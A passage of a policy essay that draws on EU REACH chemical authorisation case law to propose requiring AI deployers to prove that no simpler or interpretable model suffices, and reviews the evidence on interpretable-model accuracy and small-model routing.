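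The General Court did allow the Commission to grant authorisation when an alternative is available in general but isn't technically or economically feasible for the applicant. The benefits must outweigh the risk, and the applicant must submit a substitution plan that commits it to specific steps and a timetable for switching.

On appeal, the Commission argued that nobody could meet this standard of proof, since every scientific assessment contains some uncertainty. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Commission v Sweden* (2021). It held that applicants don't need absolute certainty and that the Commission may disregard negligible doubts after a thorough examination, but the Commission's doubts in this case had been substantial. The Commission had limited the permission to cases of real need, but this condition only restated the legal test.

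The Commission's second argument bears directly on Rudin's zero margin. It accepted that there were substitutes on the market but said that they performed less well, and that it had chosen to tolerate no loss of performance. The Court replied that such a threshold would be unlawful because it would tend to defeat the regulation's purpose, which is to replace hazardous substances. When the Commission reconsidered the application, its *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022 refusing an authorisation* (2022) applied a more flexible standard. A weaker substitute is normally infeasible only if the applicant shows that it or its customers could not accommodate the loss with reasonable extra effort. The Commission refused permission for four uses. Permission for the other two had already lapsed because the company had not filed for renewal.

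### Permission while the case is pending

The refusal came more than eight years after the application and nearly seven years after the sunset date. Meanwhile, the company could keep selling the pigments for the four remaining uses, because REACH lets a company that applied in time continue until the Commission decides.

Annulling the authorisation could have made matters worse, because the company would again have been an applicant awaiting a decision, free of the authorisation's limits of 2,100 tonnes a year for the yellow pigment and 900 for the red. The Court of Justice therefore kept the unlawful authorisation in effect until the Commission could replace it.

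In a later case on chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating, the Court kept the annulled authorisation in effect for only one year. According to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice judgment in case C-144/21* (2025), the conditions attached to the authorisation lapsed in April 2024, but companies could keep using the substance until a new decision, which the Commission had not made more than a year later. The Commission had also found that 12 other pending applications did not analyse alternatives fully enough, mostly because they did not justify the performance they required.

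A burden of proof on the applicant therefore achieves little if the applicant can carry on while the authorities deliberate. An AI rule would also need a default for this period. It could keep a capable model out of new deployments until the decision, but allow a fixed extension for a system that a hospital already depends on, with the safety conditions still in force.

### Did REACH make companies switch?

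The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) thinks so. Its main evidence comes from 24 early authorisations that had expired or were about to, whose holders had to file a review report if they wanted to continue. ECHA's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021) gives two versions of the result. The underlying table shows annual tonnage falling from 19,168 to 587, a drop of 97%, which matches the 0.6 kilotonnes in the main text. A note on corrections to the text also gives 97%, but its figures, 19 and 0.9 kilotonnes, work out to 95%.

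The bigger problem is that ECHA counted a use as zero if no company filed a review report for it. This applied to 16 of the 24 uses, which had totalled 6,978 tonnes. For the other eight, the volume fell from 12,190 tonnes to 587. If all 16 uses had continued unchanged, the total reduction would be 61%. The true figure is probably well above that, since using the substance without permission would be illegal. But a company that filed no report may have switched to a substitute, closed or moved production abroad, or its customers may have obtained their own authorisations, as happened with one use of chromium trioxide. The figures are also volumes that companies applied for, and a cautious first-time applicant might ask for more than it needs.

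ECHA also points to substances that nobody applied to use, which it expected to number 24 of the 54 on the list. In *Assessment of the Authorisation Process under REACH*, a report for the German Environment Agency, Wirth, Reihlen and colleagues (2021) counted 22 with few or no applications and found no study that explained why. The requirement might have been very effective, or companies might have abandoned the substances before it took effect. Wirth and colleagues still judged that authorisation generally achieves its aims and helps drive hazardous substances off the market.

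ChemSec and ClientEarth's *How to find and analyse alternatives in the authorisation process* uses individual decisions to argue that the Commission granted authorisations even when alternatives existed. Gruppo Colle, an Italian wool dyer, got permission to use sodium dichromate for dark colours. Its analysis left out the most relevant products of two rival suppliers and relied partly on tests of a yellow dye. In an aerospace case, the applicants did not list chromium-free products that some of them had developed.

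ECHA's own account gives the critics some support. It reports that its committees had recommended authorisation for every application they had assessed, though often on tighter terms, with an average review period of 8.8 years where applicants had asked for 11.5. Both accounts can be true, because total use could fall sharply while the companies most determined to continue still obtained permissions they should not have had. Wirth and colleagues found something similar in the lead pigment case, where the applicant's higher costs were enough to rule out substitutes that its competitors already used.

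### What an AI rule could copy

The uranium law's list of qualified alternatives is the easiest part to adapt. A public body could test smaller or interpretable language models on common tasks and publish a list of those that meet the required standard. A deployer would then have to rule out only the listed models, not everything on the market. Wirth and colleagues propose a similar list for chemicals, as the minimum that each applicant must consider. Challengers should be able to nominate additions, because a model that isn't on the list could not otherwise block a deployment.

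Permission could end on a fixed date, as under REACH, or when an alternative becomes usable, as the uranium recipients promised. The second approach responds faster, but a deployer that prefers its current model has little reason to check whether a simpler one has become usable. An AI rule could use both, requiring deployers to switch when the public list changes and setting an expiry date in case nobody updates the list.

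A substitution plan would suit a deployer that faces a temporary obstacle to using a simpler model. Suppose a small model can draft discharge letters well enough, but one hospital lacks the secure servers to run it. The hospital could keep using the frontier model for nine months while it installs the servers, under a plan that sets a date for each step.

Inviting rival suppliers to comment is not enough. ChemSec and ClientEarth found that many suppliers never heard about REACH consultations, and others kept quiet because the applicant might become a customer. They recommend copying EU merger control, in which the merging companies provide contact details for their competitors and customers, whom officials then question directly. In 2009 this process allowed the Commission to correct how BASF, a chemical company, had described its market.

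They also want applicants to describe a substance's function broadly. Bisphenol A in till receipts makes a dye change colour, which produces a printed image, which gives the shopper a record of the sale. A chemist who hears only about the dye will look for another chemical, while someone who hears about the record might suggest an electronic receipt. A company applying to deploy an AI system could likewise describe the task as "summarising contracts" when it only needs their renewal dates, which a simple search program might find.

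Some alternatives, such as the three-rule list that could replace COMPAS, have no supplier to argue for them, so a government may need to pay for their development and testing. The uranium law allowed exports only if the government was developing an alternative. The Italian government funded a search for substitutes for the arsenic trioxide used by glassmakers on the Venetian island of Murano. ECHA reports that some glassmakers switched while others stopped making the glass that needed it, and that arsenic in the island's air fell by 98%.

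### Where the comparison fails

Uranium enrichment is a single quantity that a laboratory can measure, and fuel with 19% U-235 is less useful for a weapon than fuel with 90%. AI models have no equivalent scale, so two honest experts may disagree about which of two models is simpler before testing either one. Chemicals are a closer comparison, because one substance may cause cancer while its substitute pollutes rivers. REACH deals with this by requiring the alternative to reduce the overall risk. A sufficiency rule that copied this requirement could not treat a model as safer merely because it is smaller or more readable.

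AI also changes much faster. REACH reviews normally come years apart, and ECHA says companies need to start preparing for renewal about three years before an authorisation expires. Puri found that the size of language model needed for a given score was falling tenfold a year. If that continues, a task that needs 70 billion weights today will need about 22 billion in six months. Proof that no smaller language model suffices could be out of date before a REACH-style authority finished reviewing it.

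Renewing the proof every six months would be practical only where testing takes little work. If eight candidates and the frontier model each attempt the same 410 tasks, there are 3,690 answers to mark. A program can mark them overnight if they are numbers, but a specialist who spends ten minutes on each would need 615 hours, or about 15 working weeks.

Proofs for the interpretability version can last much longer. If an exhaustive search shows that no decision tree of depth four reaches 90% accuracy on a set of hospital records, no later algorithm can find one for those records. The proof needs renewing when the patients change, the hospital collects new variables, or someone proposes a different kind of interpretable model.

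## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

How often a developer could prove that no interpretable model suffices depends on how far the best interpretable model falls behind the best model of any kind. For a task $T$, this gap is

$$G_T = \max_{m} P_T(m) \;-\; \max_{m \in \mathcal I} P_T(m),$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the set of interpretable models. With a relative bar and a margin of $\delta$, an interpretable model blocks even the best black box whenever $G_T \le \delta$.

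Nobody can try every model, so experiments can only estimate the accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes. They overestimate it if the researchers choose or tune the interpretable models badly, and underestimate it if the black boxes are weak. The gap is usually small for tabular data about people and loans, and very large for language.

### Rudin's claim and the doubts about it

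Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim mainly concerns tables whose columns mean something to a person, such as age or number of past offences. She wrote that once such data is properly prepared, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) or a short list of rules. She had worked on high-stakes problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding one that needed a black box. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing debate between researchers who expect a trade-off and those who think it is uncommon.

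In the best-known example, the three-rule list matched the accuracy of COMPAS. But as Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS from surveys, not with a standard machine-learning algorithm. The match therefore shows that courts don't need COMPAS, but not that three rules do as well as the best black box someone could train on the same records. For that broader claim, Rudin relies on other studies, in which interpretable and standard methods predicted reoffending about equally well for many crime types and definitions of reoffending.

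A 2018 contest is better evidence. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that black boxes and interpretable models performed equally well on the data, and a fully interpretable model she built with colleagues won the FICO Recognition Prize.

She also argues that benchmarks underrate interpretable models because they use fixed data. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. The team gained much more by reading its models, finding mistakes in the records and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and preparing the data again. This is a good reason to use an interpretable model during development, but a weaker reason to deploy one, since the team could have trained a black box on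 the corrected data.

The claim that interpretable models match the accuracy of complex ones is hard to refute if it applies only when the data is well prepared. Whenever logistic regression is less accurate, a defender of the claim can reply that better preparation would have closed the gap. A rule requiring proof that no simpler model suffices would therefore need to specify how much data preparation developers must try with the interpretable model.

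### Recent results on tables

The largest recent comparison supports part of Rudin's claim. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested a range of models on four collections of classification problems, 386 problems in all if those that appear in more than one collection count each time. These are the average accuracies, in percent, of two black boxes and two interpretable models:

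| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (black box) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost (black box) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

CatBoost, a kind of black box Rudin had in mind, builds a long series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model, learns a curve for each variable and adds up the values from the curves, so a person can see exactly how much each variable contributed. On average, weighted by the number of problems in each collection, it trailed CatBoost by only 1.1 percentage points. Logistic regression trailed CatBoost by 6.1 points. That gap is hard to reconcile with Rudin's claim unless better data preparation would have helped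 logistic regression a great deal.

TabICLv2 is a newer type of black box called a tabular foundation model. Its developers train a neural network on a huge number of tables, and the network can then use the labelled rows of a new table to predict the unlabelled ones without further training. The additive model trailed TabICLv2 by 3.5 points. With a margin of two points, the additive model's average would have blocked CatBoost but not TabICLv2.

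The true gap may be smaller than 3.5 points. Eisenberg and colleagues gave every model at most 1,600 training rows, and some tabular foundation models are especially good with small tables. They also used fixed settings for the rival methods, which a regulator would expect a developer to tune.

A smaller study, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026), found a similar pattern with a different measure, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient with diabetes, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Across the study's eight real classification datasets, four types of black box averaged 0.917, an additive model 0.900 and a linear model 0.883.

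The black-box figure averages all four types, so the best black box for each dataset would probably have done better. But the researchers left out datasets with mostly yes-or-no columns, including a well-known one on German credit risk, because such data cannot distinguish the explanation methods they were studying. In another study, logistic regression came close to the best black box on the German data.

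Selbæk and Hammer think their results lean against Rudin for another reason. They built a new predictor purely from the explanations produced by SHAP, a method that divides each prediction of a black box among its input variables. This predictor reached an AUC of 0.895, almost the same as the additive model's. They concluded that a hospital could keep the more accurate black box and, by explaining it, learn nearly as much as it would have from an additive model.

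This only partly answers Rudin's objection that an explanation can be wrong about the model it explains. The SHAP-based predictor accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs. The rest came from calculations the explanations did not capture, and a patient harmed by one of those calculations would get a misleading account of what happened. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their scores don't measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

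### Why studies disagree

An average gap says little about a particular task, and a sufficiency rule applies to one task at a time. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, compared models on seven datasets using macro F1. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's picks for that class that are right) with recall (the share of the class that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

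Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If 90 of 100 emails are ordinary and a model labels all 100 as ordinary, its accuracy is 90%. Its F1 is about 0.95 for the ordinary class and 0 for the other class, so its macro F1 is about 0.47.

Their results vary widely between tasks. The fourth column gives the highest score among a random forest, XGBoost (another tree-based method) and a plain neural network. XNNTab is the researchers' own model, which they describe as fully interpretable.

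| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Best black box | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| Customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| German credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.948 |
| Forest type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.878 |
| Phase of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| Car rating | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.955 |

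On forest type, logistic regression scored about half as much as XGBoost, but the decision tree scored 0.844 on the same data, so this result does not prove that interpretable models fail. Over the seven tasks, logistic regression trails the best black box by an average of 0.25. Using the better of logistic regression and the tree on each task reduces the average gap to 0.06, and nearly half of that comes from the gesture data.

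Unequal tuning can also exaggerate the accuracy gap. Elhadri and colleagues tuned XGBoost's learning rate, tree depth, sampling and complexity penalty, but for logistic regression they tuned only the maximum number of fitting steps. A developer who wanted to deploy XGBoost would have an incentive to do the same, and the comparison would look thorough because both models had gone through the same number of tuning rounds.

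The choice of interpretable methods can matter as much as tuning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of such methods, tested nine on 137 datasets that involved predicting a number and seven on 79 datasets that involved answering a yes-or-no question. It compared the methods with one another, so its results show which interpretable models a fair comparison needs to include but don't measure the accuracy gap between them and black boxes.

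Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, clearly did best at predicting numbers, while linear models were near the bottom. A developer who tests only linear regression has tested one of the weakest candidates. On yes-or-no questions, the explainable boosting machine had a slight lead, naive Bayes (which treats each variable as separate evidence) did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped.

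Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the best method from properties of the data, such as its size and how much the classes overlap. Their approach worked for predicting numbers but gave no useful guidance for yes-or-no questions. Most of Rudin's examples, including bail and loan decisions, involve yes-or-no questions, so a regulator couldn't name the right interpretable model in advance, and the developer would have to try several. Some methods that produce especially compact models also took much longer to train, although training is a small part of the cost of a system that decides who gets bail.

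Finally, studies sometimes count models as interpretable even when nobody could read them. Billa and colleagues limited decision trees to six levels, or at most 64 leaves, because deeper trees become hard to interpret. Elhadri and colleagues allowed up to 20 levels, enough for about a million leaves. The tree that scored 0.844 on forest type may have been far too large for a person to follow. If so, the accuracy gap for readable trees is wider than the table shows.

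### Models built on an opaque embedding

Several recent models come close to the accuracy of black boxes by making only their last step readable. An earlier part, usually a large neural network, turns each row of a table into an embedding, a long list of numbers that nobody can interpret. A simple calculation then turns the embedding into a prediction.

KernelICL is a clear example. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, took a tabular foundation model and replaced its final layers with a weighted average:

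$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

Here $y_i$ is the known outcome for training row $i$, coded as 0 or 1. The weight $w_i$ is larger when the embedding of row $i$ is closer to that of the new case $x$. A doctor could see that a prediction of diabetes came mostly from particular past patients, and could look up their records.

On 55 datasets, the three versions of KernelICL averaged between 82.79% and 82.88% accuracy. A black-box model with nearly the same design and training averaged 82.91%, so the readable last step lowered accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points. The original foundation model reached 83.33% when it averaged many predictions.

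But at these settings, nobody could check a prediction by reading the training rows behind it. Miftachov and colleagues used perplexity to measure how widely each prediction spreads its weight across those rows. In the version with the most concentrated weights, a typical prediction relied on the equivalent of 12% of them. With 10,000 rows, a doctor would have to look at about 1,200 patients to check one prediction. When the researchers limited the model to five past cases, average accuracy fell to 81.28%. Making predictions checkable therefore lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points, over ten times the headline figure.

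Even with five cases, the doctor wouldn't know why the model considered those patients similar. Miftachov and colleagues found that in a diabetes dataset, the model's chosen neighbours resembled the new patient especially closely in blood glucose and body mass index, both major risk factors. That is reassuring, but it took a separate analysis to show this, and they did it for only one dataset.

Eisenberg and colleagues openly acknowledge the same weakness in their own model, TICL³. It fits one linear formula to the whole dataset, then uses an opaque embedding to find rows similar to each case and fits a correction to them. This gives each case a set of coefficients that exactly reproduce the model's score. TICL³ trailed TabICLv2 by only 1.1 points on average. However, the coefficients don't explain how the model selected the similar rows, and a variable with a coefficient of zero can still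 affect the outcome by changing that selection. A lender could show a rejected applicant a formula in which her postcode has a coefficient of zero, even though a different postcode would have changed the formula and got her the loan.

On ten datasets, the single formula was right 76.1% of the time. Adding the correction, which depends on this hidden step, raised this to 89.9%.

XNNTab has a related problem. It splits a neural network's internal signals into separate features and predicts with a weighted sum of them. A second program then looks for an if-then rule that describes the rows that most strongly activate each feature. For one feature in the income data, the rule describes unmarried people under about 38 and below a certain level of education, but only 61% of the rows that strongly activate the feature fit it. Some features have no rule at all. Predictions use about three features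 on average for spam, but 115 for forest type. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that their method adds the rules afterwards and that the rules are sometimes incomplete. Rudin criticizes explanations of black boxes for the same faults.

None of these three models is interpretable in the sense that a person can follow its calculations from inputs to answer, but all three are easier to inspect than the black boxes they came from. A rule can account for this by ranking models by readability instead of sorting them into two groups. It would place KernelICL below an additive model and above an ordinary foundation model. If the additive model wasn't accurate enough for a task, the rule could still block the foundation model in favor of KernelICL, provided its margin allowed for a loss of accuracy of about half a percentage point.

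### Images and text

Sparsity doesn't help with images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin suggested a different standard, based on how an expert would explain a decision. A birdwatcher might say that a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat look like those of other clay-colored sparrows. Rudin and her colleagues built neural networks that work similarly. During training, a network picks out typical parts of the training images, called prototypes. It then compares parts of a new image with the prototypes and adds up the similarities to choose a species. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes the team built them from.

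This is good evidence that making the last step readable sacrifices little accuracy for images too. But the network still calculates similarity with an opaque embedding, so a user can see that it matched a bird's throat to a prototype but not whether it matched the colour, the texture or the lighting. Whether a rule would block black-box image models therefore depends heavily on whether prototype networks qualify as interpretable enough.

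The gap is much larger for language. OpenAI researchers have made one of the most serious attempts to build a language model whose calculations people can follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each part of such a model connects to only a few others, so it is easier to trace how the model reaches an answer.

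To test this, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest group of connections, or circuit, that could do it. They froze every other part of the model at its average value so that it couldn't pass on information about the particular example. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

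In one model, nine connections were enough to choose the correct quotation mark. One part detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records which kind it was, and a later part copies this information to the end of the text. When the researchers deleted a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on its task collapsed, which is good evidence that the model used it.

Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number fixed, makes the model easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Larger models can improve on both counts, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A language model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, has around a hundred times as many. The researchers describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to reach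 frontier capabilities. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reported both the size limit and the need for substantially more computing power.

Reading the circuits is also slow. The researchers examined three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. A hospital that wanted to use a language model to write discharge letters would need to understand a very large number of circuits, most of them more complicated than one that chooses a quotation mark.

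Another approach is to build recognisable concepts into the model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the model's internal state $\bar h$ is a sum of three parts:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

The first part, $\hat k$, adds up contributions from known concepts, which are labeled in the training data. The second, $\hat u$, adds up contributions from concepts that the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is a remainder. For a sufficiency rule, it matters most how much the model relies on the known concepts, because if it does its difficult reasoning in $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$, a list of those concepts explains only the easy part of the answer.

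Some tasks that involve text don't need a language model. The spam data in the seven-task comparison are mostly frequencies of particular words and characters, so they form an ordinary table. Logistic regression scored 0.921 on them and the best black box scored 0.957. A company may therefore have a good interpretable option for sorting emails, but it has none for answering them.

### Do people catch more errors with a readable model?

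A loss of accuracy could be worthwhile if people catch more of an interpretable model's mistakes. Suppose a black box is right 92% of the time and an interpretable model 90% of the time. If people catch none of the black box's mistakes, they must catch at least a fifth of the interpretable model's to match the black box's 8% error rate. If they already catch 30% of the black box's mistakes, because some answers are obviously odd, they must catch at least 44% of the interpretable model's. These figures leave out correct answers that people wrongly overrule.

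The best-known experiments on this question had discouraging results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked about 3,800 people, across several experiments, to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some people could see how the model calculated them. The researchers also varied whether the model used two variables or eight.

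People who could see the workings of a two-variable model were better at anticipating its output than people who couldn't, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake the model made about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues questioned whether interpretable models are easier to understand than black boxes. They tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important variable in two public-policy problems. People sometimes did as well with black boxes as with interpretable models, and more information about a model sometimes confused them.

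These results are evidence against the hope that a judge or loan officer will spot a bad score just because they can see its formula. They are weaker evidence about specialists, because the people estimating apartment prices were members of the public who had to judge each case as it came up. An auditor can spend a week with a model before anyone uses it and look for mistakes that affect thousands of cases.

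One encouraging example of this kind of checking comes from Gao and colleagues, who read by hand a circuit that determines how many brackets should close a list in Python. The circuit estimates how deeply the brackets are nested by averaging over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and the complete model failed as expected when they tested it. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on the same lists, so reading one model had exposed a fault in others.

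Rudin describes a neural network for examining X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and described the machine rather than the patient. She argues that nobody could have overlooked this in an interpretable model. That is plausible, but the researchers who studied the neural network found the problem too, so the example doesn't show how many more mistakes people would catch with an interpretable model.

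The evidence that readable models help auditors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they safeguard individual decisions. A rule that gives up accuracy for readability should also require audits. Otherwise, the people affected by the model get its extra mistakes without much of the benefit.

### Where the rule would change decisions

Requiring proof that no interpretable model suffices would matter most for tables with meaningful columns, where interpretable models often give up a few points of accuracy or less. The requirement could change which models lenders use to assess applicants and which scores courts use to predict reoffending. Even there, the result depends on how much accuracy loss the rule allows and which models count as interpretable.

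These choices strongly affect the outcome on the seven tasks that Elhadri and colleagues studied. With a margin of zero, neither logistic regression nor the decision tree would block the best black box on any task. With a margin of 0.03, one of the two would block it on three tasks (income, customers leaving and German credit risk). If the rule also accepted XNNTab as interpretable, the best black box would be blocked on six tasks, and only the forest-type black box could still be deployed. The standard deviations of the scores reached 0.032, so a careful test might change some of these results.

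The rule would have less effect where the columns of a table are measurements that mean little individually. On the gesture data, which track a person's body movements, the decision tree scored 0.448 and the best black box scored 0.638, a difference larger than any sensible margin.

The rule would block almost no deployments for most of the work that people now give to frontier models. No interpretable model can draft a contract, summarise a meeting or repair a large program, so a developer who proposes a frontier model for one of these tasks could truthfully report, without running any tests, that no interpretable model comes close.

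## When a smaller language model is enough, and when it does more harm

For work such as drafting contracts or repairing programs, only the capability version of the rule can change which model a company deploys. The simpler models in that comparison are smaller language models, which companies already have a reason to use as much as possible because they are cheaper. The evidence on whether using them also makes people safer is mixed.

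### Routing and cascades

Most systems in use send every request to the same model, according to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026). A company that wants a small model to do part of the work can use a router, which examines each request and picks one model for it. It can also use a cascade, which sends every request to the small model first, then to a larger one if the answer seems inadequate. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) credits the idea of a cascade to FrugalGPT, which tries a sequence of models and stops once an answer passes a quality threshold.

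The obvious decision rule for a cascade is to escalate whenever the small model is unsure. But the large model may be no better at the same request, and it sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) proposes a rule that allows for this. For each request $x$, the cascade uses the small model's output to estimate

$$G(x) = P(\text{small wrong, large right}) - P(\text{small right, large wrong}),$$

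and escalates the requests with the largest $G(x)$, up to a fixed budget. $G(x)$ equals the large model's chance of being right minus the small model's. Suppose the small model has a 40% chance of answering a question about an obscure law and the large model has 45%, while on a piece of arithmetic their chances are 70% and 95%. A rule based on confidence would escalate the legal question and gain 5 percentage points. A rule based on $G(x)$ would escalate the arithmetic and gain 25.

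In the notation of *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), $s_i$ is 1 if the small model is right about request $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, $l_i$ is the same for the large model, and $r_i$ is 1 if the cascade escalates the request. Over $N$ requests, the accuracy of the whole cascade is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(1-r_i)\,s_i + r_i\,l_i\big].$$

Suppose the small model in the cascade answers 800 of 1,000 requests and gets 776 right. The cascade escalates the other 200 to the large model, which gets 160 right. The cascade's overall accuracy is then 93.6%.

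A cascade in effect applies a sufficiency rule to each request, with its decision rule in place of the proof. A developer couldn't use it to show that a less capable system suffices, though, because the cascade still contains the large model and only runs it less often.

The benefit of routing requests between a small model and a frontier model depends on whether the decision rule can tell easy requests from hard ones. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which the small model is right 90% of the time, the frontier model is right 99% of the time, and the company needs 98%. A router that can't tell the requests apart can still be correct on average by predicting a 90% chance that the small model will succeed on each one. But to reach 98%, it has to send about 89% of requests to the frontier model. A router that could identify the requests the small model gets wrong would need to send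 at most 10%. A small model's high average score therefore doesn't show that anyone can identify the requests it can safely handle.

### How many requests small models handle

In the largest measurement, *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave about a million requests to more than 20 language models that can run on a personal computer or workstation. Half of the requests were real ChatGPT prompts, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems. The study found that small models could successfully answer 88.7% of all the requests.

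That figure appears to count a request as a success for the small models if any of them got it right. No company can choose models this way in practice, because it would have to know the right answer first. The method also counts lucky guesses. One of the test sets has ten options per question, and if ten models guessed at random, at least one would be right 65% of the time. On three of the four test sets, picking the best small model for each request even beat picking the best frontier model for each request, probably because there were many small models to choose from.

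The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 71.4%, up from 23.2% for the best small model in 2023. A model with 4 billion weights reached 49.6%. About 70% is therefore a better estimate of what one small model could do in late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. GPT-OSS-120B is small only in the sense that it uses fewer than 20 billion of its 120 billion weights for each token, so a rule that ranked models by total size would not classify it as small.

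The standard for success also varied. For the real prompts, a small model succeeded if another AI model rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, an open model that was weaker than the best closed models of the time. Every request in the main study was a single question with a single answer. Two models that seem equally good on such requests can differ greatly as agents, because an agent may take 100 steps to finish a job. If any mistake ruins the job, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of 100-step jobs, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes 90%.

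### The case for small models in agents

Belcak and colleagues nevertheless argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models are powerful enough for most of what agents do. They define a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and runs fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

Belcak and colleagues mainly argue that an agent uses only a narrow part of a language model's abilities. The software around the model breaks a job into pieces, and many of them are repetitive, such as pulling a date out of an invoice or filling in a form for another program. These tasks don't need a general model's broader abilities, which can even cause errors. A model that can format an answer in several ways may occasionally use one that the surrounding software cannot read, while a small model trained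 on a single format is less likely to. Belcak and colleagues also estimate that running a model with 7 billion weights takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

They support this with benchmark results. Phi-3 small, with 7 billion weights, matched same-generation models with up to 70 billion weights on language understanding and code, and xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o at calling tools. Some comparisons are with older models, such as the finding that SmolLM2, with at most 1.7 billion weights, matched 70-billion-weight models from two years earlier. Matching those models would be strong evidence under a fixed performance standard, if they were good enough for the job, but weak evidence under a standard tied to the best current models.

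Belcak and colleagues most often hear the objection that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because performance improves predictably with size. They reply that studies of this relationship keep the model's design constant, whereas developers can design small models differently, fine-tune them for the task and give them more time to reason. This answers the objection only if the small model needs to be good enough rather than the best, because a company could fine-tune the large model too, and it might still be slightly ahead.

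Another objection is that a large model may work better because it understands language and the world more deeply. They reply that the agent will already have broken the problem into steps too simple for deeper understanding to matter. But something has to break the problem up correctly, and they accept that a system may need a large model for open conversation or general reasoning, with small models doing the rest. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models by default, but reserves large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgement.

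Belcak and colleagues outline a procedure for switching an existing agent to small models. A company records the agent's requests to its large model, groups them into recurring tasks, fine-tunes a small model for each task on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and retrains as the work changes. This would be a good way to find a sufficient model, but the examples come from a large model already in use, and a rule requiring proof before deployment would prohibit that use. The company could instead run the large model on old records without acting on its output, much as some banks build machine-learning models only to test the model they use.

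### Where cost and safety disagree

If small models can do so much of the work, a company hardly needs a regulator to tell it to use them. Elbakoury and colleagues work through an example with made-up but realistic prices, in which the frontier model costs 25 times as much per request as the small one. If a share $\varphi$ of requests goes to the frontier model and $\rho$ is the price ratio, routing divides the bill by

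$$R = \frac{\rho}{\varphi\rho + (1-\varphi)}.$$

Sending 5% of requests to the frontier model, instead of all of them, cuts the bill to about an eleventh.

Companies have the least financial reason to look for a smaller model when their agents mostly do long, difficult work, which is the kind that worries people most. If the 2% of requests that need the frontier model are long jobs that use 100 times as many tokens as the others, routing the other requests to a smaller model cuts the bill by only about a third, because the long jobs account for most of it.

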